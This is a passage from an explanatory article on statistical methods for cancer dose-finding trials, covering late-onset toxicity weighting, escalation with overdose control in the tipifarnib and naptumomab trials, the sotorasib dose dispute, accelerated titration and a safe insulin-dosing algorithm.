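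The investigators could wait for complete results from each group of three before enrolling the next. For 36 patients, that means twelve three-month waits, three years in total, in a trial that could otherwise have enrolled everyone in six months. Thall suggests saving some of this time with a "look ahead" rule, which lets the next patient start immediately if no possible result from the patients still under observation would change the next dose.

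Statisticians can also record harm sooner than they can confirm its absence. Hawila and Wages (2025) explain in *Shift Models for Dose-Finding in Ordered Groups with Late-Onset Toxicity* that a DLT counts on the day it happens, but a patient counts as free of one only at the end of the observation window. Statisticians overstate the risk if they leave out the unfinished patients and understate it if they treat those patients as safe.

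The time-to-event continual reassessment method, which Cheung and Chappell introduced in 2000, gives unfinished patients partial weight. In the ordinary CRM, a patient who gets through the window without a DLT multiplies the weight on each value of *a* by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the chance of a DLT at that patient's dose. In the time-to-event version, a patient with no DLT so far contributes

1 − *w* × *p*,

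where *w* is usually the share of the window that the patient has completed. It is one third after one month of three. A patient who has a DLT counts in full at once.

The four-level trial from the previous section, with its target of 0.25, shows the effect. Three patients have taken level 2 without a DLT, and the window is three months.

| Time each of the three patients has completed | Estimated risk at level 3 | Estimated risk at level 4 | Recommended next dose |
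|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 0.35 | Level 3 |
| One month | 0.21 | 0.33 | Level 3 |
| Two months | 0.18 | 0.30 | Level 4 |
| Three months | 0.16 | 0.28 | Level 4 |

If the statistician had treated the patients as safe after one month, the model would already have recommended level 4. With partial weights it does so later. (A rule against skipping levels would hold the next patient at level 3 in either case.)

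Yet the recommendation still changes at two months, and whether that is reasonable depends on when the drug causes harm. Weighting patients by time completed assumes that the risk is spread evenly over the window. If the drug causes all of its DLTs in the third month, three patients who have completed two months provide no evidence about its safety, but the formula counts each as two thirds of a success. Thall therefore pairs time-to-event designs with a safety rule that can delay enrolment while earlier patients are still being followed.

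Some trials with long observation windows make no adjustment for late toxicity. Hawila and Wages developed their design after a radiotherapy trial at the University of Virginia that counted DLTs for up to 90 days and enrolled one or two patients a month. Three to six patients would typically have been under observation at any time, but the original design did not account for late toxicity.

No weighting scheme can count harm that begins after the observation window closes. In November 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance that asks for a window of at least one treatment cycle, according to The Priority Review's *FDA draft guidance sets out how early-phase solid tumor protocols should handle* (2026). A trial like ceritinib's, in which problems appeared after the third cycle, would meet that minimum and still not count those problems.

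### When the highest tolerable dose is the wrong goal

Some critics of dose escalation object to the MTD itself. Choosing it as the dose assumes that more drug means more benefit. That was reasonable for older chemotherapy, but many newer cancer drugs block a specific molecule that the tumour depends on. Once a dose blocks nearly all of it, a larger dose may add only side effects. In its final guidance, *Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products* (2024), the FDA notes that lower doses of these drugs may work about as well as the MTD, and that some trials never reach an MTD. Patients may also take these drugs for months or years. Grade 1 or 2 diarrhoea would not count as a DLT, but a patient who has it every week may stop taking an effective drug.

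Sotorasib, a lung-cancer pill made by Amgen, became the best-known test of this argument. *Dose Optimization in Oncology Drug Development*, a 2023 review, reports that the investigators planned doses of 180, 360, 720 and 960 milligrams a day for the first trial and found no DLTs. They therefore took the highest dose into the next trial. But patients showed no sign of doing better on higher doses, and the body seemed unable to absorb much of the extra drug. *Improving the Dosing Schedules of Targeted Anticancer Agents*, a 2025 review, cites FDA data showing similar amounts of the drug in the blood at doses from 180 to 960 milligrams. The FDA gave sotorasib accelerated approval at 960 milligrams in 2021 and, for the first time, required a company to re-examine a dose after approval.

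*Sotorasib (960 mg or 240 mg) once daily in patients* (Hochmair, Vermaelen and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 209 patients to one of two doses. The table adds the 2025 review's figures for severe side effects and for patients who stopped treatment.

| | 960 mg (eight pills) | 240 mg (two pills) |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour shrank enough to count as a response | 32.7% | 24.8% |
| Median time before the cancer grew or the patient died | 5.4 months | 5.6 months |
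| Median survival | 13.0 months | 11.7 months |
| Severe side effects | 35.6% | 19.3% |
| Stopped treatment | 12.5% | 9.6% |

US Senator Dick Durbin wrote to Amgen that the lower dose had similar efficacy and much less toxicity. Amgen argued in *LUMAKRAS® (sotorasib) Dose Comparison Study Results* that 960 milligrams had the better balance of benefit and risk because it produced a higher response rate and longer survival. The trial was too small to formally test which dose works better. By a rough calculation, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in response rates runs from 4 percentage points in favour of the lower dose to 20 in favour of the higher one. For severe side effects, the interval runs from 4 to 28 points worse on the higher dose. The extra harm is therefore better established than the extra benefit, though a real gain in survival would matter a great deal to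 these patients. Amgen (2023) announced that the FDA considered the requirement fulfilled, and 960 milligrams remained the approved dose.

Under the 2024 guidance, companies should make such comparisons before approval, preferably by assigning patients to doses at random. These trials need not be large enough to prove that one dose is better, so disputes like the one over sotorasib could recur. The guidance also recommends asking patients directly about their symptoms. The guidance is not binding, and The Cancer Letter's *Oncologists, advocates, FDA call for an end to MTD* notes that the FDA has no explicit power to force dose-finding studies before approval. But the FDA has leverage because it can halt a trial if the company has not adequately justified the dose. The November 2026 draft, *Early-Phase IND Protocol Recommendations for Solid Tumors*, is open for comment until January 11, 2027.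 According to The Priority Review, it advises trials that start with one patient per dose to switch to larger groups after almost any adverse event of grade 2 or worse, a much lower threshold than the usual DLT.

Escalation can also take benefit into account from the beginning. In a design that Thall developed with Cook, doctors set a minimum response rate and a maximum toxicity rate. The design drops a dose once the posterior probability that it breaches either limit passes a cut-off, usually between 80 and 95 percent. It ranks the remaining doses using combinations of response and toxicity that the doctors consider equally good. Doctors have used it in trials for stroke and leukaemia. It is harder to use when patients are very unlikely to respond. Many Phase I trials admit patients whose chance of responding is only 4 to 10 percent, and a few dozen such patients would produce too few responses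 to guide the dose. Thall describes this as the most common reason for choosing a dose on toxicity alone, though he notes that many Phase I trials have had response rates well above 20 percent.

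## Capping the chance of an overdose in the tipifarnib trial

When doctors choose a dose on toxicity alone, they still have to decide how much worse it is to exceed the MTD than to fall short of it. The CRM's usual rule treats the two errors alike. In 1998 the statisticians Babb, Rogatko and Zacks proposed escalation with overdose control (EWOC), which caps the estimated probability that the next dose exceeds the MTD. They called this cap the feasibility bound, α, and trials often start it at 25 percent. *Dose Finding with Escalation with Overdose Control (EWOC) in Cancer Clinical Trials* (Tighiouart and Rogatko, 2010) sets out the mathematics and describes a trial of the cancer drug tipifarnib that used EWOC.

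### A curve written in terms of the MTD

EWOC normally uses a two-parameter logistic curve, in which the log-odds of a DLT rise in a straight line with the dose *x*:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + β₁*x*.

Doctors have no feel for β₀ and β₁, so the method replaces them with two quantities that doctors can discuss. One is ρ₀, the chance of a DLT at the lowest dose, *x*_min. The other is γ, the MTD itself. At *x*_min the line must pass through the log-odds of ρ₀, and at γ it must pass through the log-odds of the target rate θ. Two points fix a straight line, so the log-odds at any dose *x* are

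logit(ρ₀) + (*x* − *x*_min) / (γ − *x*_min) × [logit(θ) − logit(ρ₀)],

where logit(*p*) is short for log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Suppose the lowest dose is 60 and carries a 10 percent risk, the MTD is 300 and the target is one third. A dose of 180 is halfway between 60 and 300, so its log-odds are halfway between −2.20 and −0.69, which is a risk of 19 percent.

The statistician gives each combination of ρ₀ and γ a starting weight and updates the weights after every patient, as in the CRM. Adding up the weights over ρ₀ gives a posterior for the MTD alone. The next dose is the α-quantile of that posterior, the dose with a share α of the weight below it. With α at 0.25, there is a one in four chance under the model that the patient's next dose is above the MTD. Any higher dose would exceed the cap. Zacks, Rogatko and Babb proved that, of all designs that stay within the cap, this one underdoses patients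 by the smallest average amount.

A simpler version fixes ρ₀ in advance and estimates only one parameter. Tighiouart and Rogatko had designed these trials for more than ten years, and none of the clinical researchers they worked with had chosen this version. The researchers were too unsure of the risk at the starting dose.

### Pricing an overdose

The choice of α implies a view about how bad each kind of error is. Choosing the α-quantile is the same as minimising the expected value of a loss, defined as

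- α × (γ − *x*) if the dose *x* is below the MTD, and
- (1 − α) × (*x* − γ) if it is above.

Raising the dose by one milligram adds 1 − α to the loss if the MTD is below the dose and subtracts α if the MTD is above it. Raising the dose therefore lowers the expected loss until (1 − α) times the probability of an overdose equals α times the probability of an underdose, which happens when the probability of an overdose is α.

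An overdose therefore counts (1 − α)/α times as much as an underdose of the same size. At α = 0.25 the ratio is 3, so a dose 40 milligrams too high counts the same as one 120 milligrams too low. Doctors who consider an overdose five times as bad as an equal underdose should set α at one sixth.

This loss is measured in milligrams, which is a crude measure of harm. An overshoot of 50 milligrams produces the same loss whether it raises the patient's risk to 40 percent or to 90 percent.

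The feasibility bound, α, limits the chance that a dose exceeds the MTD, which is different from the share of patients who will be harmed. Many patients tolerate a dose above the MTD, and some have DLTs at doses below it. Suppose two trials each have a target DLT rate, θ, of one third, and each is about to give a dose with a 25 percent chance of being too high. In the first trial, the risk of a DLT is 5 percent if the dose is acceptable and 40 percent if it is too high, so the patient's overall risk is 14 percent. In the second, those risks are 30 and 90 percent, and the overall risk is 45 percent. Both doses satisfy a feasibility bound of 25 percent. Tighiouart and Rogatko stress that investigators choose α and θ independently, and that an α above θ does not mean patients will have DLTs at more than the target rate.

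### Thirty-three patients on tipifarnib

Tipifarnib, then known as R115777, blocks an enzyme that activates Ras, a protein involved in cell growth. In 1999, Fox Chase Cancer Center in Philadelphia used EWOC to design a trial of the drug for patients with advanced, incurable cancer. Patients took it by mouth for 21 days and then rested for seven. The target toxicity rate was one third, and doctors assessed DLTs by the third week. Doses could range from 60 to 600 milligrams per square metre of body surface (mg/m²).

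At the start, the investigators treated every MTD between 60 and 600 as equally likely, and likewise every value of ρ₀ from zero to one third. They set α at 0.3 as a compromise between the drug's possible benefit and its side effects, and raised it in small steps to 0.5 as results came in.

The first patient took 60 mg/m². If that patient had no DLT, the rule alone would allow the second patient

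60 + 0.3 × (600 − 60) = 222 mg/m²,

nearly four times as much. The first result makes no difference to this number. At the lowest dose the chance of a DLT is ρ₀ whatever the MTD is, and the prior treated ρ₀ and γ as independent, so a good result there changes the estimate of ρ₀ and leaves the estimate of γ where it was. The jump comes entirely from the range that the doctors wrote down. With an upper limit of 1,000 instead of 600, the same rule would have allowed 342.

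If the true MTD were 150 and the risk of a DLT at a dose of 60 were 10 percent, the risk at 222 would be 62 percent according to the curve. The flat prior gave a one-in-six chance that the MTD was 150 or lower. Averaged over the whole prior, the chance of a DLT at 222 is roughly 35 percent, slightly above the target, even though the chance that 222 exceeds the MTD is only 30 percent.

Tighiouart and Rogatko do not report what the second patient took, so it is unclear whether the doctors accepted a jump of this size. Wheeler and colleagues, who tested several versions of EWOC in a 2017 study, note that clinicians may find the second dose too high so early in a trial. Starting α at 0.10 would have lowered the second dose to 114. Tighiouart, Rogatko and Babb later developed priors in which a higher risk at the starting dose goes with a lower MTD, and found that these made trials safer with almost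 no loss of accuracy.

After 33 patients, the posterior median of the MTD was 328 mg/m². That was also the next dose, because α had reached 0.5. The 95 percent interval for the MTD ran from 160.5 to 536.1 mg/m². Before the first patient, it would have been 513 mg/m² wide, so the trial had narrowed it by about a quarter.

By this stage the design gave no extra protection against overdosing, since under the model 328 was as likely to be above the MTD as below it. If α had stayed at 0.3, the next dose would have been near 280, judging by the width of the interval. A dose far above the MTD becomes less likely as the estimate improves, which is the usual argument for relaxing the cap, but in this trial the estimate had improved only modestly.

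The cap also depends on a reasonable prior. Tighiouart and Rogatko acknowledge that if the true MTD is very close to the starting dose, it takes many patients for the median of a flat prior to settle there. If the MTD is above the upper limit, escalation slows as it approaches the limit and can never reach the right dose.

### Raising the cap after a toxicity

EWOC is coherent when α is fixed. A DLT makes lower values of the MTD more likely, so every quantile of the posterior falls or stays the same, and so does the next dose. But if α rises at the same time, the next dose is a higher quantile of the new posterior and may exceed the last dose.

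In *Incoherent dose-escalation in phase I trials using the escalation with overdose control*, Wheeler (2016) measured how large a rise in α this takes. He simulated a trial of the chemotherapy drug 5-fluorouracil, with doses from 140 to 425 mg/m² and α fixed at 0.25. The 24th patient took 260 mg/m² and had a DLT, and the next patient took 252. Raising α to 0.30 at that point would have given the next patient more than 260. Real trials have raised α in steps of that size.

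The danger was smaller early in the trial. After a DLT in the second patient, α would have had to jump from 0.25 to 0.50 to increase the dose. As data accumulate, each new result moves the posterior less, so a small rise in α can outweigh it. A strong prior has the same effect from the start. In Wheeler's simulations with strong priors, raising α to about 0.30 was enough to increase the dose by the tenth patient.

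Wheeler and colleagues prevent this by tying the cap to good results instead of to the number of patients. Their toxicity-dependent bound for the next patient is

α_min + (0.50 − α_min) × (number of patients without a DLT) / *S*,

up to a maximum of 0.50. The count leaves out the first patient, since a DLT in that patient would stop the trial. *S* is the number of good results needed before the dose can follow the median. For a trial of 40 patients with a target of one third, they suggest setting *S* at 12⅔, so that the bound reaches 0.50 about halfway through on average. Starting from 0.25, each good result then adds about 0.02. A DLT adds nothing. The posterior moves down while α stays the same, so the next dose cannot rise.

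### What a tighter cap costs

To compare this bound with the alternatives, Wheeler and colleagues simulated the same kind of 5-fluorouracil trial in ten scenarios. The true MTD ranged from 165 to 400 mg/m², and the curves included steep and shallow ones. For each method and scenario they ran 1,000 trials of 40 patients, once with a continuous range of doses and once with six fixed levels from 150 to 400. The methods were

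- α fixed at 0.25;
- α held at 0.25 and then raised to 0.50 by 0.05 per patient, starting with the tenth;
- α raised in equal steps that reached 0.50 halfway through the trial;
- α started at 0.10 and raised by 0.05 after each patient without a DLT; and
- the toxicity-dependent bound.

The fixed cap caused the fewest DLTs on average but usually found the MTD less accurately. With six dose levels, it gave the true MTD to a smaller share of patients than any other method in eight of the ten scenarios. In the other two, the lowest dose was the MTD. The fixed cap did best there, giving that dose to 66 and 40 percent of patients, because its cautious escalation kept more of them at the lowest level.

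Some of the inaccuracy comes from how investigators choose the final dose. With α fixed at 0.25, they keep treating patients below the trial's median estimate of the MTD. If they then recommend the median, the dose tends to be too high, and may be higher than any patient has taken. The dose that the next patient would have received tends to be too low. With continuous doses, recommending it was still more biased than using rising caps, but scored about as well on an overall index of accuracy. Doctors who insist on a fixed cap can therefore avoid the worst errors by choosing the final dose this way, though that dose will tend to be low.

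The toxicity-dependent bound performed about as well as the rising caps that ignore toxicities. In the eight scenarios where the right dose was above the lowest level, a schedule starting from the same α gave the MTD to at most one percentage point more patients. The incoherent increases that the bound prevents were also rare. With continuous doses, at most 0.42 percent of scheduled increases in α led to a higher dose after a DLT, by 1 to 11 mg/m². With six levels, such dose increases were rarer, but each raised the dose by 50 mg/m². Wheeler and colleagues argue for the toxicity-dependent bound partly because doctors who see even one recommendation to raise the dose after a DLT may lose confidence in the design.

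Doctors have been slow to adopt EWOC in any form. Wheeler and colleagues cite a review of 1,235 Phase I cancer trials published from 1991 to 2006, of which three used it. Regulators have sometimes resisted it too. *Escalation with Overdose Control is More Efficient and Safer than Accelerated Titration* (Rogatko, Cook-Wiens and colleagues, 2015) recounts that in June 2012 the FDA rejected a proposal to use EWOC and imposed accelerated titration, a variant of the traditional method. The paper responds with simulations in which accelerated titration performed poorly against three versions of EWOC, though Rogatko was not a neutral judge, being one of EWOC's inventors.

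*Dose Finding in Oncology Trials Guided by Ordinal Toxicity Grades* (Tighiouart and Rogatko, 2024) proposes a more recent version that uses milder side effects to adjust the dose before a DLT occurs. The dose increases less after a patient whose worst side effect is grade 2 than after one who has nothing worse than grade 1. The cap still applies to the MTD.

### Blocking a dose and eliminating it

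Many trials that use a two-parameter logistic model apply a different cap, often under the same name. Bean, Weber and Widmer explain in *Guiding Oncology Dose-Escalation Trials*, a guide to software for such trials, that under the standard rule a dose is eligible only if the posterior probability that its DLT rate exceeds 33 percent is no more than 25 percent. The investigators then choose among the eligible doses. *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* reports that in a trial of ceritinib, the lung-cancer drug mentioned earlier for its late side effects, each new patient took the largest dose that satisfied a 25 percent cap of this kind.

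If the target toxicity rate is also 33 percent, this interval rule and EWOC cap the same probability, because a dose exceeds the MTD exactly when its DLT rate exceeds the target. If the target is 25 percent, a dose with a true DLT rate of 30 percent is above the MTD, so EWOC counts it as an overdose, but the interval rule does not.

The Bayesian optimal interval design has a much looser limit. It removes a dose, and every dose above it, for the rest of the trial once at least three patients have taken that dose and the posterior probability that its rate of dose-limiting toxicity exceeds the target is above 95 percent. If this rule removes the lowest dose, the trial stops. When the design's ordinary table lowers the dose, the trial can return to the higher level later.

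The next table applies both limits to the same results, with a target of 33 percent. For simplicity, the calculation assumes that every DLT rate was equally likely beforehand and leaves out results at other doses.

| DLTs at the dose | Probability that the DLT rate exceeds 33% | 25 percent cap | Elimination rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 20% | Allows the dose | Keeps it |
| 1 of 3 | 60% | Blocks it | Keeps it |
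| 2 of 3 | 89% | Blocks it | Keeps it |
| 3 of 3 | 99% | Blocks it | Removes it |
| 1 of 6 | 27% | Blocks it | Keeps it |
| 3 of 6 | 83% | Blocks it | Keeps it |
| 4 of 6 | 96% | Blocks it | Removes it |

The cap requires evidence that a dose is acceptable before investigators give it, while the elimination rule requires strong evidence that a dose is harmful before they permanently drop it. Most results in a small trial fall between these two standards. For example, one DLT in six patients is half the permitted rate, yet it narrowly fails the cap. In a real trial, the logistic model would also use results at lower doses and a more informative prior, so it could estimate a lower overdose risk from the same six patients.

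This strictness can stop a trial too early. *A hybrid design for dose‐finding oncology clinical trials* compares seven designs, including the one it proposes, in 15 scenarios. The logistic model with the 25 percent cap had a low rate of correct selection, especially when the first dose was the MTD, and the paper suggests that the cap may be the reason. This is plausible, because if a dose's true DLT rate is 30 percent, a model needs a great many patients before it is 75 percent sure that the rate is below 33 percent. Some statisticians instead recommend a cap between 30 and 40 percent, which in their simulations found the MTD more often with little extra overdosing.

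Other researchers prefer to build caution into the CRM. Mozgunov and Jaki (2019), in *Improving safety of the continual reassessment method via a modified allocation rule*, keep its one-parameter curve but add a single setting that trades accuracy against the number of patients who receive overly toxic doses. A simpler option is the restricted CRM, which limits how fast the dose may rise. Ji, Lewinger and colleagues (2019), in *Improvements to the Escalation with Overdose Control design*, found that it performed more stably than EWOC across a wider range of dose-toxicity curves, and judged EWOC impractical in its original form. Their modified versions of EWOC had some advantages over the restricted CRM but worked well only when the prior was about right. They consider the restricted CRM the better choice for most cancer trials.

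## Kidney-cancer patients overdosed in the naptumomab trial

A cap on the chance of an overdose protects patients only if the estimated MTD applies to them. The designs described so far assume that everyone in a trial has the same MTD. Tighiouart and Rogatko report a trial whose design accounted for one difference between patients but not another, and patients with kidney cancer were apparently overdosed as a result.

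### A safe average and a harmed subgroup

The drug, naptumomab estafenatox (ABR-217620), links part of an antibody, which attaches to tumour cells, to a modified bacterial toxin, which provokes the immune system to attack them. Some people already have antibodies against the toxin, for example from past staphylococcus infections, and these can neutralise the drug. Doctors had to set each patient's dose of a predecessor drug by antibody level. The developers had altered the toxin in naptumomab to avoid this, and the trial partly tested whether they had succeeded.

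The investigators used EWOC with a target toxicity rate of 20 percent and a model that included antibody level. The feasibility bound stayed at 25 percent for the first nine patients, then rose by five points with each new patient to 50 percent. From about the fourteenth patient on, the design therefore gave no extra protection against overdosing. The investigators first enrolled patients with lung cancer and later added patients with kidney and pancreatic cancer, but the model did not distinguish between the cancers.

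| | Patients | Patients with a DLT | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney cancer | 11 | 4 | 36.4% |
| Lung or pancreatic cancer | 28 | 2 | 7.1% |
| Everyone | 39 | 6 | 15.4% |

The overall rate was below the target, so it did not reveal that some patients had been overdosed. When Tighiouart and Rogatko fitted the model to each group separately, they found that the kidney-cancer patients had received too much of the drug and the others too little.

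With only six DLTs, this is uncertain. If they had fallen at random among the 39 patients, four or more would have landed in the kidney group about 4 percent of the time. But Tighiouart and Rogatko made the comparison after the trial, and their 95 percent interval for the effect of cancer type runs from −4.6 to 0.6 on the log-odds scale, which includes zero. Some biological evidence also suggests that kidney patients were more sensitive to the drug. Eisen, Hedlund and colleagues (2014), in *Naptumomab Estafenatox*, report that these patients had larger rises in interleukin-2, a molecule that activated immune cells release. The recommended doses for later trials were 15 micrograms per kilogram a day for kidney cancer and 22 for the other two cancers.

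Antibody level, which the model did include, had no clear effect on toxicity, and Tighiouart and Rogatko concluded that the altered toxin had worked. That conclusion was complicated by a later trial, which randomly assigned 513 kidney-cancer patients to an existing drug with or without naptumomab. Naptumomab did not extend survival overall. In some countries, patients had much higher antibody levels than the early trials had suggested. Among patients with below-median levels of both the antibodies and a marker of immune activity, the risk of death was 41 percent lower with naptumomab. Exploratory subgroup results like this often fail to hold up, and this one concerns benefit, not toxicity. Still, the early trial provided little evidence about high antibody levels, because most of its patients had low ones.

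### Giving each group its own MTD

A characteristic such as cancer type enters EWOC's logistic curve as one extra term, η*z*:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + β₁*x* + η*z*.

Here *z* is 0 for a kidney patient and 1 for anyone else. Setting *p* to the target rate θ and solving for *x* gives each group its own MTD:

MTD = [logit(θ) − β₀ − η*z*] / β₁.

The two MTDs differ by |η/β₁|. With invented values of 0.1 for β₁ and −0.7 for η, the difference is 7 micrograms, which matches the gap between the recommended doses of 15 and 22. A design that ignored cancer type would target a dose with an average risk of 20 percent. With 11 kidney patients for every 28 others, that dose is about 20 micrograms, at which kidney patients would face a 29 percent risk and everyone else 17 percent.

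With the extra term, EWOC caps the probability that the next patient's dose exceeds the MTD for that patient's group. Because the groups share β₀ and β₁, a result in one group also changes the estimate for the other. In *Incorporating a Patient Dichotomous Characteristic in Cancer Phase I Clinical Trials*, Tighiouart, Cook-Wiens and Rogatko (2012) simulated this design, one that ignored the characteristic, and one that ran a separate trial in each group. Each simulated trial had 42 patients, half in each group, and a target DLT risk of 33 percent. A dose counted as an overdose if its true DLT risk was above 38 percent.

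The table gives results for two scenarios, with doses on a scale from 0 to 1. In the first, the sensitive group's MTD is 0.4 and the other group's is 0.8. In the second, both are 0.4, so the characteristic is irrelevant.

| Design | Sensitive patients overdosed when the groups differ | Patients overdosed when the groups are alike | Mean squared error of the MTD estimate when the groups are alike |
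|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the characteristic | 53% | 21% | 0.07 |
| Includes it in the model | 37% | 18% | 0.14 |
| Runs separate trials | 21% | 21% | 0.09 |

(The paper also lists nearly equal DLT rates for the two groups under the design that ignores the characteristic. That is hard to square with two groups taking the same doses and tolerating them so differently, so the overdose figures seem the better guide.)

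Tighiouart and colleagues conclude that investigators lose little by including a patient characteristic that turns out not to matter. Their figures support this for safety, since overdosing hardly changed, but not for accuracy, since the reported error roughly doubled in all four scenarios where the groups were alike. Running a separate trial for each group worked surprisingly well, but each trial needs enough patients, and one for the kidney patients would have had only 11. Groups also shrink quickly as investigators add characteristics. Three yes-or-no characteristics would divide the 39 naptumomab patients into eight groups of about five.

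Machine-learning researchers have tried to get more out of small groups. Chien, Bruinsma and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Exploration in Dose Finding Clinical Trials with Heterogeneous Participants*, propose a design called SAFE-T, which estimates a toxicity curve and a benefit curve for each group and lets results in one group inform the others. Its curves have no fixed shape. They come from a Gaussian process, a statistical method that assumes nearby doses have similar effects and gives a measure of uncertainty at every dose. A dose is allowed only if

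- its estimated toxicity, plus a margin for uncertainty, is below the limit, and
- it is no more than one level above the highest dose already tried in that patient's group.

In the main simulations, the first three participants take the lowest dose. Up to the fifteenth participant, the design then assigns the highest allowed dose or, if the group has already tried it, the allowed dose whose toxicity is most uncertain. After that, it chooses among the allowed doses based on benefit.

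Chien and colleagues tested SAFE-T on 18 invented scenarios with 51 participants in two groups. In 16 scenarios, SAFE-T gave unsafe doses less often than 3+3, the CRM and an earlier machine-learning design, or about as often as the best of those three. When they varied the group sizes in one scenario, 3+3 and the CRM gave far more unsafe doses to the sensitive group, while SAFE-T kept such doses rare in both groups. The comparison favours SAFE-T because the tested versions of 3+3 and the CRM did not use group membership. A fairer comparison would have used a CRM or EWOC model with the extra term. The safety proof also assumes that the true toxicity curves are of the kind specified in advance.

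SAFE-T requires investigators to name the groups before the trial. The naptumomab investigators knew every patient's cancer type but left it out of the model, so SAFE-T would have helped them only if they had thought to group patients by cancer type.

### Raising the dose for the same patient

Sometimes nothing recorded at the start identifies the sensitive patients. Simon, Freidlin and colleagues, in *Accelerated Titration Designs for Phase I Clinical Trials in Oncology* (1997), illustrate how much this can matter with a simulated trial based on data from a real cancer drug. A typical patient could reasonably take dose level 16 or 17. The right level was 14 or 15 for a patient one standard deviation more sensitive than average, and 19 for a patient one standard deviation less sensitive. Each level was 40 percent higher than the one below, so the less sensitive patient could take about four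 or five times as much as the more sensitive one. Any single recommended dose would be too high for some patients and too low for others.

A patient's own reactions can reveal this kind of difference. Simon and colleagues propose accelerated titration designs, in which a patient takes a higher dose in the next course of treatment if their worst side effect in the last one was grade 0 or 1. The dose stays the same after a grade 2 side effect and falls after anything worse. The trial also starts with one new patient per dose level instead of three. It switches to the usual groups of three to six after the first DLT or the second grade 2 side effect.

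One version raises the dose in 40 percent steps throughout. Another takes two of these steps at a time, roughly doubling the dose, until the switch. A more cautious variant of the second also counts side effects from patients' later courses when deciding whether to switch. To compare these with a standard 3+3 design, Simon and colleagues fitted a model to 20 past trials of nine drugs, then simulated 1,000 new trials from each fit, with three courses per patient. "Undertreated" patients are those with no side effect worse than grade 1.

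| Average per trial | Patients | Undertreated | Worst side effect grade 3 | Worst side effect grade 4 | Share of patients with grade 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 3+3 | 39.9 | 23.3 | 5.5 | 1.9 | 18% |
| Accelerated, 40 percent steps | 24.4 | 7.9 | 6.2 | 3.0 | 38% |
| Accelerated, doubling | 20.7 | 3.9 | 6.8 | 4.3 | 53% |
| Accelerated, doubling, all courses counted | 21.2 | 4.8 | 6.2 | 3.2 | 45% |

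The designs chose the MTD about equally accurately. Compared with 3+3, the cautious doubling design spared about 18 patients per trial from undertreatment and caused about two more severe reactions. Simon and colleagues considered that risk acceptable. For a person deciding whether to join, the last column matters more, where the chance of a severe reaction rises from 18 to 45 percent. In return, the chance of undertreatment falls from 58 to 23 percent. Someone hoping for a last effective treatment might well accept that exchange, but they could not learn of it from the count of two extra reactions per trial.

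Most of the change comes from using one patient per dose level. When Simon and colleagues ran the cautious doubling design without raising any patient's own dose, 7.0 patients were undertreated instead of 4.8, and 8.2 had severe reactions instead of 9.4. Within-patient escalation therefore spared about two patients per trial from undertreatment but led to roughly one more severe reaction. Its main attraction is fairness to the early patients, who would otherwise stay on the weakest doses.

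Doctors adopted these designs cautiously. In *Accelerated titration designs*, Dancey, Freidlin and Rubinstein (2006) found 36 published trials that used them, with 911 patients. Only 20 of the trials let a patient's own dose rise. In four trials, the accelerated phase exceeded the dose the investigators eventually recommended. Thirteen patients died from side effects, one of them at a dose given in the accelerated phase.

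Dancey and colleagues judge this acceptably safe, but 13 deaths in 911 patients is 1.4 percent, and they cite a rate of about 0.5 percent for Phase I trials over the previous decade. The trials tested different drugs, so the designs may not explain the gap. But investigators tended to choose these designs for drugs they expected to be relatively safe, which makes the higher rate harder to attribute to the drugs. They concede that escalating quickly at the start may also have contributed to overdoses later in a trial. They advise against fast escalation when a drug's toxicity rises steeply with dose, when the harm may be irreversible, or when patients are likely to differ widely.

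### When earlier doses affect the later result

Simon and colleagues' model also allows for the delayed effects of earlier doses that Le Tourneau and colleagues warned about. The severity of a patient's worst side effect in a course is

log(*d* + *aD*) + *b* + ε,

where *d* is the current dose and *D* is the total of all earlier doses. The number *a* sets how much the earlier doses still count, *b* is the patient's lasting sensitivity, and ε is variation from one course to the next. Cut-off points turn the severity score into a grade.

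Suppose a patient takes 100, 140 and then 196 milligrams, and *a* is 0.24, the value that Simon and colleagues estimated for one trial of the drug pyrazine diazohydroxide. In the third course the patient's body responds as if to a first dose of

196 + 0.24 × (100 + 140) = 254 milligrams.

If the patient then has a DLT, an investigator who ignores the earlier doses will blame the 196-milligram dose, although a new patient starting at that dose would be less likely to have one. There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because patients reach the higher doses only if they tolerate the lower ones, so the results at those doses come from people who are hardier than average. The model can separate the two effects because it has a term for each, but only with data from patients who stay for several courses. Many leave after one or two because their cancer has grown.

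Only three of the 20 past trials showed substantial cumulative toxicity. Dancey and colleagues quote this analysis's conclusion that such toxicity is too rare to justify banning within-patient escalation. The evidence is weaker than it appears, because only 9.5 percent of the patients in those trials had their own dose raised. Data from the other patients could show the effect of repeating a dose, but not of repeatedly raising it.

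As a safeguard, some protocols let a patient move up to a higher dose only after new patients have taken it. Dancey and colleagues consider this rule cumbersome but note that it helps distinguish immediate from cumulative harm. They also recommend treating a minimum number of new patients at every dose level and basing the decision to go higher on those patients' results.

### Insulin doses for one simulated patient at a time

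Insulin is better suited to learning from one person, because people with type 1 diabetes take it before meals and a blood test a few hours later shows whether the dose was right. *ESCADA*, a 2022 paper by Demirel, Celik and Tekin, presents an algorithm that learns each patient's response separately. It starts from doses believed to be safe and tries a new one only if its model predicts, with a margin for error, that blood sugar will stay between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre. The range has a lower and an upper limit because both too much and too little insulin are harmful.

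Demirel and colleagues tested it on 30 virtual patients in a diabetes simulator, with 30 different meals for each patient and 15 successive doses for each meal. The starting doses came from a dose calculator of the kind patients already use, with either ordinary settings or settings the researchers had tuned to each patient.

| | Blood sugar too high | Blood sugar too low | Average (target 112.5) |
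|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calculator | 14.3% | 6.1% | 144 |
| Algorithm starting from it | 1.5% | 0.3% | 122 |
| Tuned calculator | 0% | 0.2% | 124 |
| Algorithm starting from it | 0.2% | 0.07% | 116 |

The algorithm's safety proof requires safe starting doses, which the ordinary calculator did not always supply. The algorithm usually recovered, but only after some harmful doses. A well-tuned calculator was about as safe as the algorithm, whose main advantage was getting closer to the target. But tuning a calculator for a real patient takes knowledge of that patient, which the algorithm is supposed to acquire.

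The model also assumes that the same meal, starting blood sugar and dose have the same expected effect every time. It has no equivalent of Simon and colleagues' carry-over term, so it could not detect that the doses it had already recommended were changing a patient's response to insulin.

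## Two first-in-human disasters, TGN1412 and BIA 10-2474
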